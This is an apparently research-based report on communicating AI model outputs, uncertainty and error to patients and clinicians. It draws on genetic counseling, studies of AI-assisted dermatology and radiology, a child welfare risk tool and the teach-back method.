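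The team revised the materials after reviews by experts and patients. Some readers disliked a picture of a pair of scales, so the team replaced it with a figure shrugging its shoulders. In the final round, ten people with a variant of uncertain significance found the materials clear, and several said they finally understood their result. But the study had no comparison group and did not test whether the materials changed anyone's decisions. The materials are a sensible model for a leaflet about an AI output, though there is little evidence yet that they work better than an ordinary letter.

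Professionals differ in how much they tell patients about uncertain results. For *Views of Israeli healthcare professionals regarding communication of genetic variants*, Levin Fridman, Raz and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people, mostly genetic counselors and doctors. Many warn patients before the test that a result can be "gray". One counselor said this makes the later conversation much easier, because she can remind patients that they had discussed the possibility. When the test finds a variant of uncertain significance, some play it down. One said, "I just tell them it's normal." But another interviewee explains everything known about the variant, even to patients who can't follow it.

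Playing down a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is understandable, because taking one too seriously can do harm. One counselor described a patient who had died young of a heart attack and had a VUS in a gene related to heart disease. The team advised relatives with the same variant to have regular checks. Many years later, none of them had developed heart problems, but the patient's brother had apparently been turned away from military service because of the variant.

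"Normal" is the wrong word for a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), because a patient may feel deceived if the laboratory later reclassifies it. *Understanding Your Genetic Test Results*, from the American breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, says a VUS is inconclusive "but is probably negative". That wording is short and fair, since most reclassified variants turn out to be harmless.

Explainers of AI outputs can't borrow this reassurance. When a model fails to produce a reliable score, the patient may be unusual precisely because they are unusually ill. Unless the clinic has checked what happened to earlier patients without a reliable score, it can't call the result "probably negative". The transplant doctor might say:

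"We can't learn much from the computer model in your case, because its developers had data on very few patients like you. That isn't good news or bad news about your kidney. We should go by your blood tests and the biopsy, so let's look at those."

The Dutch study suggests that people need the last sentence. That sentence also keeps them from treating the missing score as a reason to operate or to do nothing.

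### Ambiguity aversion

Telling people about uncertainty can affect what they choose. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In the standard example, people win a prize if they draw a red ball from one of two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people choose the first urn. They also choose it when black wins, although the unknown urn can't be the worse choice for both colors. A patient with the same preference might accept a treatment with a 9% risk of harm but refuse it if the doctor gives the risk as 5% to 13%.

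Some people dislike uncertainty enough to avoid information. An oncologist in the Israeli study said that some patients decide against a genetic test after hearing that about 30% of results are gray. This is a legitimate choice, and they could not have made it if the doctor had kept quiet about the gray results.

Ranges can make people worry more, but the effect depends on how the range is shown. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups with 48 American adults, most of whom worried more about a colon cancer risk "between 5% and 13%" than about one of 9%. Others worried less or didn't care. In a later experiment, a range in text increased worry and made the risk seem larger, while a range on a bar graph had the opposite effect. But another experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph, so graphs may not reliably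 reduce worry. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that ranges caused more worry among less optimistic people.

*Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs* uses data from a national US survey to show that noticing uncertainty is separate from being bothered by it. Researchers had often inferred ambiguity aversion when people who saw medical advice as conflicting were also pessimistic about their health. The survey asked about tolerance directly. In 15 analyses, the link between perceiving ambiguity and people's beliefs about health did not depend reliably on how well they tolerated it. An explainer therefore can't assume that a patient who mentions conflicting advice is upset by it, and should ask.

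How a risk is framed also affects how uncertain it seems. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people saw individual risks with intervals around them and rated the information as slightly more uncertain when it was worded negatively rather than positively. They also considered higher risks more uncertain, which was reasonable because the intervals around those risks were wider.

Changes to a prediction also need explaining. The guidance on scientific assessments describes research in which people took a revised forecast as the start of a trend. If a clinic updates its model and a patient's risk goes from 12% to 16%, the patient may think their health is getting worse and will continue to. If the patient's health hasn't changed, the explainer should say that the increase comes from the model update.

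### How people interpret an AI's stated confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence level to their answers, as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not sure, but". This can mislead people. "90% confident that this is a melanoma" sounds like a 90% chance of melanoma, but the two are the same only if the system is well calibrated for patients like this one. A chatbot generates its expressions of doubt like the rest of its text, so someone has to test whether its answers are wrong more often when it hedges.

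People do respond to stated confidence, though only slightly in one experiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* reports that participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Participants who also saw an explanation were no more or less confident than those who didn't.

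People can respond to an AI's stated confidence without making better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions were no better, because they too struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. A warning about low confidence helps only if the person who gets it has a better way to judge the case. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but a patient reading the same warning at home often can't do anything except worry or call the clinic.

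People may treat a verbal hedge as a reason to doubt an answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. This would explain findings that seem contradictory. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, and one by Zhou and colleagues in which such phrases prompted people to check for themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without becoming more accurate.

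Which answers an AI hedges on therefore matters more than how it phrases the hedges. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 30. If 15 of the wrong answers are among those 30, a person who checks every hedged answer will catch 15 of the 20 errors. If the hedges are placed at random, that person will catch about 6. If the AI hedges on all 100, the hedges don't help anyone choose which answers to check. This may be why people in a study by Xu and colleagues, also cited in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, trusted the AI more and did better at the task when it expressed an appropriate amount of uncertainty than when it expressed too little or too much confidence.

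A longer explanation can also make an answer seem more certain. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Human explainers could easily have the same effect. A patient may think a score is more reliable if the doctor spends ten minutes on it than if the doctor mentions it in passing.

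*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people adopted the AI's answer in about 82% of cases when they were least confident in their own answer, and in about 36% when they were most confident. Patients usually know little about the question a medical model addresses. If they behave like the least confident participants, they will tend to accept whatever they understand the output to mean, and a caveat at the end may come too late to change their minds.

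Rechkemmer and Yin, in work summarized in *Referential Uncertainty*, found that the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. Patients rarely see enough cases to judge an AI's accuracy themselves, but the explainer can tell them its record. If a skin tool reports melanoma with 90% confidence, and 120 of the 200 patients the clinic has followed up after that reading had melanoma, the explainer can leave out the 90% and say that about 60 of every 100 people with this reading had the disease.

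## Explaining reasons and errors without creating overtrust

Patients who know how often a model is right may still ask why it gave them this result. A good answer can help them notice something the model left out. But reasons also persuade, and people who can't check them may trust a wrong output more than if they had seen only the number.

Researchers have studied the effect of explanations on trust far more often than their effect on safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of research with clinicians, found 33 studies that measured trust, and trust rose in 24 of them. Only six measured safety. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found mixed effects or none.

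### Persuasive explanations of skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin disease that show what can happen when the AI is wrong. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged from photographs whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was wrong about two of the moles.

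Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its stated confidence. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see nothing else and others to see one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that had contributed to the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people got better at recognizing harmless moles. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of explanation.

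| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations have the best overall figure only because the AI was right on ten out of twelve moles. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for a less accurate AI, written explanations would do more harm than good when it was right less than about 58% of the time. A model that is right 83% of the time overall could easily fall below that for patients with an unusual condition. The extra harm from written explanations was statistically significant, but the differences in the overall column were not.

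Poor explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and when the AI was right, poor written explanations swayed people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar photographs. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

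A separate model classified each mole, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for whatever answer that model had given. In one case, the classifier mistook an odd-looking but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that answer by noting that the two halves of the mole had different shapes. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Human explainers, too, often have to account for an output they didn't produce.

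### Explanations for doctors

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs and could list up to three possibilities for each. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped them most and the written explanations least, although that difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy.

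Xu and colleagues conclude that medical experience protects doctors from an AI's mistakes. They have some support for this, since 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's equally wrong one has followed the AI without scoring any worse. (Experienced physicians have shown automation bias in other experiments.)

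A similar problem affects the finding about who deferred most. The researchers called people "deferential" if they got an image right only when the AI did. Among lay people, this group had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI's answers, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. People who are bad at recognizing melanoma will often be wrong about the two moles that the AI got wrong, even if they ignore it, so the group may include people who did not defer. It is still plausible that people who are worse at a task lean on the AI more.

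Specialists may get more out of an explanation because they can check each step. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI, and the others had advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms.

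| Form of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed it when the diagnosis and the reasons were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% (the first diagnosis listed) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

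Radiologists did worst with the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it gave them an illusion of completeness, so they stopped looking for other diagnoses. An explainer who offers a patient several possible reasons for a high score could create the same illusion, and should mention that the real reason may not be among them.

The case for step-by-step reasoning is less clear. Spitzer and colleagues argue that it helps doctors catch the AI's errors, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of diagnoses correct instead of 75%. In cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the advice made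 the most difference, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favored step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasons were sound. Among those who saw step-by-step reasoning, 90.8% followed a correct diagnosis when the reasons were correct, and 94.0% did when they were faulty.

An earlier experiment suggests that the form of an explanation can affect doctors without their noticing. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw boxes around the areas that supported the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical X-ray. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%,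 a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes made physicians quicker to accept advice, right or wrong, but physicians didn't rate that advice as significantly more useful. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

### What a list of factors means

AI tools often come with *feature attributions*, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. The heat map in the skin experiment was one kind. Another is a list of factors that raised or lowered a score, like the one in the Berlin kidney tool. People can badly misunderstand such lists, even though they look easy to read.

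Zytek, Liu and colleagues (*Sibyl*, 2021) worked with child welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county was introducing a model that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The researchers built a tool that lists the factors behind each score, with red bars for those that raised it and blue bars for those that lowered it.

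In their example, a child's two past referrals to child welfare *lowered* the score because the tool compares each child with the average referred child, who had more than two. Without that explanation, the result seems absurd, especially since one reason for using such models is to notice children whom people have reported repeatedly.

In a model that simply adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, the usual calculation is

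contribution = weight × (this child's value − the comparison group's average).

Suppose each past referral adds 1 point to the score and the average referred child has 5 past referrals (both numbers are invented). For a child with 2 past referrals, the contribution is 1 × (2 − 5) = −3 points. If the tool instead compared the child with all children in the county, who average close to 0 past referrals, the contribution would be about +2. The child's score is the same either way, but the contributions change because they add up to the difference between that score and the comparison group's average score.

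A caseworker could tell the parents:

"The computer compares your family with other families reported to us. Most of them have had more reports than your two, so this brought your score down. That doesn't mean two reports are a good sign."

Other factors had no obvious explanation. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had considerably lowered a score and wrote, "I can't imagine [that] is protective." It is more honest for an explainer to say that nobody has worked out why than to guess that families with gaps in their records have had less contact with the authorities.

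The labels may have added to the confusion. The designers avoided the term "positive contribution" because a higher risk score is bad news, and used the screeners' own terms, "risk factor" and "protective factor". Screeners use "protective factor" to mean something like a trusted adult in the child's life, so the label doesn't fit a missing birth date, even if it lowers the score.

Related inputs can also make a list of factors misleading. The Colorado model used a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child was under one. An age group could have a large effect while age seemed to have none. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by adding the related contributions together. An explainer whose tool doesn't do this should look for related factors before telling anyone that age didn't matter.

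The most tempting mistake is to treat the factors as causes. Screeners wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk, but the model had not learned about causes, so its output couldn't show them this. Suppose the transplant patient's score is high partly because he has had many blood tests lately. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so skipping tests might lower his score, but it wouldn't help his kidney. The doctor should tell him this, because a patient who sees "frequent blood tests" among the factors raising his risk could reasonably decide to have fewer.

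Heat maps, like the risk graph for the infant videos, don't show what the model detected in the parts they highlight. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* also warns that some maps highlight broad areas instead of the precise details of a lesion, and that others can change substantially after tiny changes to the image.

It isn't clear that attributions lead to better decisions. Screeners in Colorado called the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, but the study used synthetic inputs to the model, so nobody could check whether their decisions improved. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They found the AI's support useful, particularly when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses. If people like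 a list of factors mostly because it matches what they already think, it won't correct many errors.

### Reasons that come after the decision

Doctors don't always know exactly how they reached their decisions. Menon and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes rely on intuition, and that their explanations may partly be stories put together afterwards to match the decision to a valid line of reasoning. The risk of giving such an explanation is greater when a person explains an AI output, because they have no memory of the reasoning to draw on.

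"Why?" can mean two different things here. The transplant patient may want to know why the model gave him a high score, which his doctor can answer only in part. Or he may want to know why the doctor thinks the kidney is in trouble. The doctor can answer that from blood tests and biopsies, whether or not the model used them. It is easy to answer the second question as if it were the first, for example by saying, "The computer is worried about your biopsy." A more accurate answer would be:

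"The software lists your last three blood tests among the main things that raised the score. I can't see exactly how it combined them. I'm worried about the scarring on your biopsy, and I would be even without the software."

If an explainer is making a claim about the model, it matters when a reason comes to mind, even if the reason is true and relevant. The lopsided shape of the harmless mole was a real feature, but it lent false support to a wrong prediction. The timing doesn't matter if the explainer is defending their own advice, because the patient can ask about the biopsy and another doctor can examine it.

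Before giving a reason for a high score, explainers can ask themselves whether they would have found an equally good reason for a low one. If a patient has both worrying and good test results, a doctor can probably explain any score by picking the results that match it, so it is better to mention both kinds.

### Errors worth explaining

Describing the kind of error that could affect people's decisions is more useful than telling them "the model isn't perfect," which gives them nothing to act on. The first two rows of the table use the model at the general clinic from the earlier example. The other details are invented.

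| Kind of error | What the explainer could say |
|---|---|
| False alarm | "Of every 116 people the model flags here, 98 don't have the condition. That's why we do another test before treating anyone." |
| Miss | "The model didn't flag you, but it misses about 1 in 10 people who have this condition. If the pain comes back, don't let this result put you off calling us." |
| Unfamiliar case | "You've had two transplants, and hardly anyone in the model's data had. I wouldn't rely on this score." |
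| Weaker results for some groups | "The developers tested it on very few people over 75, so we don't know how well it works at your age." |
| Convincing but false reasons | "The computer wrote this explanation after the prediction was made. It may sound right, but I can't confirm that those were the real reasons." |
| The same error in many cases | "Another clinic that uses this model would probably get the same answer, so that wouldn't be a real second opinion." |

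Unfamiliar cases can be hard to spot, because a case that looks ordinary to a person may be unlike a model's training data. Menon and colleagues mention a model that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the background of the picture. An ordinary husky in front of the wrong background would be difficult for that model. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a human wouldn't. Explainers therefore can't assume that a model will be right about cases that look easy to people.

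Repeated errors are probably the least familiar kind to patients, who are used to getting a second opinion. If two doctors each miss 1 in 10 cases of a disease and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same case about 1 time in 100. But if two clinics run the same model on the same records, the second will miss every case the first missed, so 1 in 10 will still go unnoticed. Real doctors fall somewhere in between, because some cases are hard for everyone. A fault can also affect many people before anyone notices, as it did when the Dutch probation service used swapped formulas for years.

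Nobody needs to hear about all six kinds of error. Someone the model has flagged mostly needs to know about false alarms, and someone it hasn't flagged needs to know about misses. The other kinds are worth mentioning when they apply to the person or could change what that person does next. It also helps to describe errors routinely, because an explanation that comes only after something has gone wrong sounds more like an excuse.

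### Warnings, examples and judging first

Warnings about AI errors seem to help a little, as they did in Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments. But the participants could check the samples themselves. A patient usually can't check a kidney score, so a warning needs to come with something the patient can do, such as asking for another test.

There is less evidence about giving examples of a model's past failures. Xu and colleagues recommend that AI tools for the public show how uncertain and fallible they are in each case, but their experiments didn't test this. An example is easier to remember than a percentage, which could help or cause new problems. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people turned away from algorithms because they tolerated errors from algorithms less than errors from humans. Anyone who describes a striking failure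 should also say how common such failures are. For example, a doctor might say that the model missed a patient last year whose kidney failed within weeks, and that it has missed 3 of the 40 such patients at the hospital so far.

A third approach is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues tested this in both of their experiments. In half the conditions, participants decided first and then saw the AI's answer. In the other half, they saw the answer from the start, made a decision, and then reconsidered it with the answer hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians.

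The order may still have affected how much people deferred. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, says that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share of "deferential" participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is about four people. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

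But people who judge first may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed their own ideas, but made little difference afterwards. Judging first still seems reasonable when a wrong suggestion could do serious harm, provided that the clinician then takes any disagreement with the software seriously. The Norwegian clinicians who tested the cerebral palsy tool did so when they re-examined the infant with the unexpectedly high score.

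Patients can rarely make an independent medical judgment, but they have information that the model lacks. Before showing the transplant patient his score, the doctor could ask how he has been feeling and whether anything has changed since his last visit. If he mentions that he stopped taking a drug two weeks ago because it made him sick, they have found a problem that the score may not reflect. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis needs a similar conversation. The explainer can ask what the patient noticed before consulting the chatbot, which separates the symptoms from the chatbot's interpretation.

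### Trust that comes from the explainer

Even an explainer who gives no reasons can make a model seem more trustworthy. Yang and colleagues tested this with customers of a large German savings bank, who could invest in personal loans. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, gives the number of customers as 137. The customers first made their own choices. Some then received advice from an AI, and others received advice that a banker had finalized after seeing the AI's suggestion. A third group received the same advice as the second but thought it came from a banker alone.

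Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. The bankers had changed the advice considerably, but its average quality had stayed about the same. Customers also followed it about as closely when they thought the banker had worked alone, so they don't seem to have believed that a banker and an AI together were especially accurate. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people mainly felt more comfortable with advice that a human had been involved in.

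In this case the extra trust helped customers because the advice was good, and those who followed it did better financially. With bad advice, the same trust would have cost them money. Medical results also differ from investment advice, and a frightened patient may rely on a familiar doctor even more than a customer relies on a banker. Yang and colleagues' finding about riskier loans suggests this, although nobody has tested it with patients.

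Interviews with patients suggest that doctors pass on their trust in AI. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found three studies in which patients were more likely to trust an AI system if their own clinical team endorsed it. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, a patient called Ottar said that if experts had experience with an AI tool and trusted it, "I have no basis to question it". Most people rely on experts in this way for MRI scanners and drugs, and doing so is sensible if the experts have checked what they endorse.

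Doctors who trust an AI tool may not have checked it themselves. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the doctors interviewed were broadly familiar with AI but had limited technical knowledge of it. If a patient trusts the AI because the doctor does, and the doctor trusts it because the hospital bought it, the patient may be relying on a check that nobody made.

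Explainers can't stop patients from trusting them, and shouldn't want to. But they can say which parts of the result they have checked. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends telling patients clearly which part is the algorithm's estimate and which is the clinician's recommendation. The transplant doctor could do both:

"The software puts your risk at 30%. I've looked at your biopsy myself, and it worries me too. I haven't seen any figures on how well the software performs at this hospital. My advice to start talking about dialysis is based mainly on the biopsy."

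If the doctor has checked nothing, "I can't tell you whether this score is right" is a better answer than a confident summary of what the screen shows.

### The cost of too little trust

Ignoring a good model can do as much harm as following a bad one. In the skin experiment, lay people with the AI's help judged 75.8% of the moles correctly, compared with 83.3% for the AI alone. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had its advice, so some of them must have rejected correct advice. Both experiments used older language models, and as models improve, rejecting their advice will usually reduce accuracy more.

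Patients may also trust a doctor less for using AI. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, a randomized online survey, mentioning that a doctor used AI lowered people's trust in the doctor and their intention to seek help. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly, as did people of different ages and levels of education. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly refused to use AI for the diagnosis, so a doctor could gain trust by giving up a tool that makes their diagnoses more accurate.

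These were intentions, and real patients may behave differently. In the eye-doctor experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, people whose trust fell were not significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice. Still, if even a few people put off seeing a doctor, they could be seriously harmed.

The Colorado screeners show how professionals can undertrust a model. They tended to ignore a score that disagreed with their intuition, and the reason they gave most often for trusting a score was that it matched their intuition. A score that people accept only when they already agree with it can't draw their attention to a child they have overlooked. The screeners may often have been right, though. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, which is a good reason for caution that a better explanation could remove.

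People who knew less about child welfare relied on the model more. Before testing the tool with screeners, Zytek and colleagues tried it on 12 data and social scientists, who said the model had affected their decision "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One of the scientists wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case and had deferred completely to the model. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants, but the result suggests that an explainer should adjust to the listener. Someone ready to accept any score needs to hear about the model's errors, while a skeptical professional may need to see cases where the model detected something that people had missed.

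It also helps to compare a model's errors with what happens without it. In 2018, child protection agencies in the United States investigated 56% of referrals, and found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of the cases they investigated. A caseworker may want to reject a model after hearing that most of the families it flags turn out to be safe. But the same is true of the families that agencies investigate, so the caseworker needs to know whether the model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations or fewer missed children.

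## Checking understanding, supporting the choice and following up

An explainer can describe a score and its likely errors accurately and still leave the listener with the wrong idea. The misunderstanding is hard to notice because people can remember what they heard but believe something else, as some of the Dutch women interviewed about an uncertain genetic result did. Larger Dutch studies have since compared women's beliefs with the counselors' files and letters.

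### What people recall and what they believe

Vos, Gómez-García and colleagues (2010), in *Opening the psychological black box in genetic-counseling*, surveyed 204 women an average of five years after a test of the two main breast cancer genes. More than 75% knew whether their result was harmful, uncertain or uninformative, but no more than 30% gave the associated risks accurately.

For each risk, the women rated on a scale from 1 to 7 both what they remembered the counselor saying (*recall*) and what they themselves thought and felt (*interpretation*). An answer one point off counted as wrong. Between 20% and 29% of answers about a woman's own cancer risk were accurate, depending on the question and her result. The paper also reports that 10% or fewer were accurate about whether the cancer in the family was hereditary. That figure means little, because the researchers compared these answers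 with the woman's own cancer risk, which is a different quantity.

The direction of people's errors is less clear. The paper's averages suggest that women with a harmful variant recalled a lower risk than women with an uninformative result, but its correlations suggest the opposite. Many women with a harmful variant had risk-reducing surgery after the test, so some of their low answers may have been right.

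A woman's interpretation of her own risk predicted what happened to her better than her recall of it did. Across the study's analyses, interpretation helped predict 54 outcomes, such as anxiety, quality of life and plans for surgery, while recall helped predict 18. Many of these analyses overlap, so they are not 54 separate discoveries. Surgery was a partial exception. Harmful and uninformative results predicted it directly, but after a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), the women's own beliefs predicted it. Half of the women with a VUS had preventive breast surgery after the test, compared with 57% of those with a harmful variant and 25% of those with an uninformative result. Vos, Oosterwijk and colleagues (2011), in *Perceiving cancer-risks and heredity-likelihood in genetic-counseling*, report that recall and interpretation also differed most after a VUS.

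Some women may have decided on surgery first and come to see their risk as high afterwards. Vos, Stiggelbout and colleagues (2011), in *A counselee-oriented perspective on risk-communication in genetic-counseling*, questioned another 248 women only three months after their results, which left less time for their beliefs to change in this way. Their recall and interpretation were much closer, but interpretation still predicted distress and medical decisions better than recall did. The accuracy of a woman's beliefs also depended on personal factors, such as how much she needed certainty. Someone who badly wants a definite answer may interpret an uncertain result as a yes or a no.

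The same could easily happen with an AI output. A patient at the general clinic in the earlier example could correctly repeat that 16 of every 100 flagged people have the condition and still feel certain of being one of the 16.

### How the message changes on its way to relatives

Patients also pass results on to relatives. In *A whisper-game perspective on the family communication of DNA-test results*, Vos, Menko and colleagues (2011) compared this to the children's game in which a whispered word changes as it goes around a circle. They questioned 25 patients and 70 of their relatives, and calculated the correlation between the beliefs at each step and those at the step before, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

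| Step | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| From what the counselor said to what the patient recalled | 0.40 |
| From what the patient recalled to what the patient believed | 0.30 |
| From what the patient believed to what the relative recalled | 0.08 |
| From what the relative recalled to what the relative believed | 0.25 |
| From what the counselor said to what the relative believed | 0.15 |

The biggest loss came between patient and relative. But relatives probably had a source besides what patients told them, such as the counselor's letter to the patient. Otherwise the last figure should be close to zero, since multiplying the other four gives about 0.002. In families with a VUS, relatives' recall matched the counselor's message better (0.44) than patients' recall did (0.16). The study was small, the patients chose which relatives the researchers could contact, and each figure averages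 several questions, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

Most patients tell their families about their genetic test results. In *Pathogenic germline variants in patients with breast cancer*, 160 of 169 patients said they had. *Communicating genetic test results within the family* notes that people pass on inconclusive results less often than conclusive ones. Giving patients extra help doesn't always lead more of them to tell their relatives. *Proband-mediated interventions to increase disclosure of genetic risk in families* describes a trial in which 54% of patients who had extra help told all their relatives, compared with 53% of those who didn't.

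A letter that relatives can read themselves seems more promising because it doesn't rely on the patient's memory. Patients interviewed for *Men with metastatic prostate cancer carrying a pathogenic germline variant* found their family letter clear and necessary. Fewer than 20% of the letters in the whisper-game study gave any explicit risk information for relatives.

Relatives often help with the decision, even though most AI scores give no information about the relatives' own health. The transplant patient's wife may have to help with dialysis at home, and she may know only that "the computer says the kidney is failing." His doctor could give him a page to take home with the risk in numbers, a note that red does not mean the kidney is certain to fail, and a phone number that his wife can also call.

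### Teach-back

*Teach-back* means asking people to say in their own words what they were told, then correcting what is wrong. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, stress that it tests how clear the explanation was, rather than the listener's memory. It works like this:

1. Explain one or two points, then stop.
2. Say that you want to check your own explanation, and ask the person to put it in their own words.
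3. Listen for anything missing or wrong.
4. Explain that part again in a different way.
5. Ask again, and repeat until the answer is right.

Suppose a nurse at the general clinic has told a woman that the model flagged her. "I'd like to check that I explained that clearly," the nurse says. "What will you tell your sister tonight?" The woman says she will tell her sister that a computer has found the disease. The nurse takes out a picture of 100 people and explains that 16 of every 100 people the computer flags have the disease, 84 don't, and another test will show which group she is in. The nurse asks again, and the woman says, "So I probably don't have it, but I need the other test."

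Many explainers would stop there, but Vos, Gómez-García and colleagues warn that people can accurately repeat information that they interpret quite differently. They recommend also asking people what they think of the result and what they intend to do about it. When the nurse asks, the woman says she is sure she is one of the 16, because her mother had the disease. If the model doesn't use family history, her risk could well be above 16%, and the nurse should tell the doctor. The woman also says she will put off the test until after her daughter's wedding in five months, so the nurse can find out whether the test can wait that long.

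The evidence for teach-back is encouraging but doesn't come from studies of AI outputs. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 parents and other caregivers of children. They found moderate-certainty evidence that programs including teach-back help caregivers give medicines safely, and low-certainty evidence that these programs improve knowledge about medicines. The programs often included other help, such as pictures and a standard dosing syringe, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from teach-back. Şenol and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which teach-back's effect on knowledge varied between trials.

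Studies of adults had similar results. In *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior*, 55% of 105 surgical patients fully mastered what nurses taught them with teach-back, compared with 40% of 105 who had routine nursing. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found fairly consistent gains in knowledge and self-care, but less consistent effects on hospital readmission. Most of this research is about instructions, which people can show they understand by carrying them out, as when a parent measures the right dose with a syringe. People can't show in this way that they understand a 16% risk.

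Explainers may overestimate how often they use teach-back. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes medical residents who believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5%. After training, they used it 53% of the time.

### Helping someone choose without choosing for them

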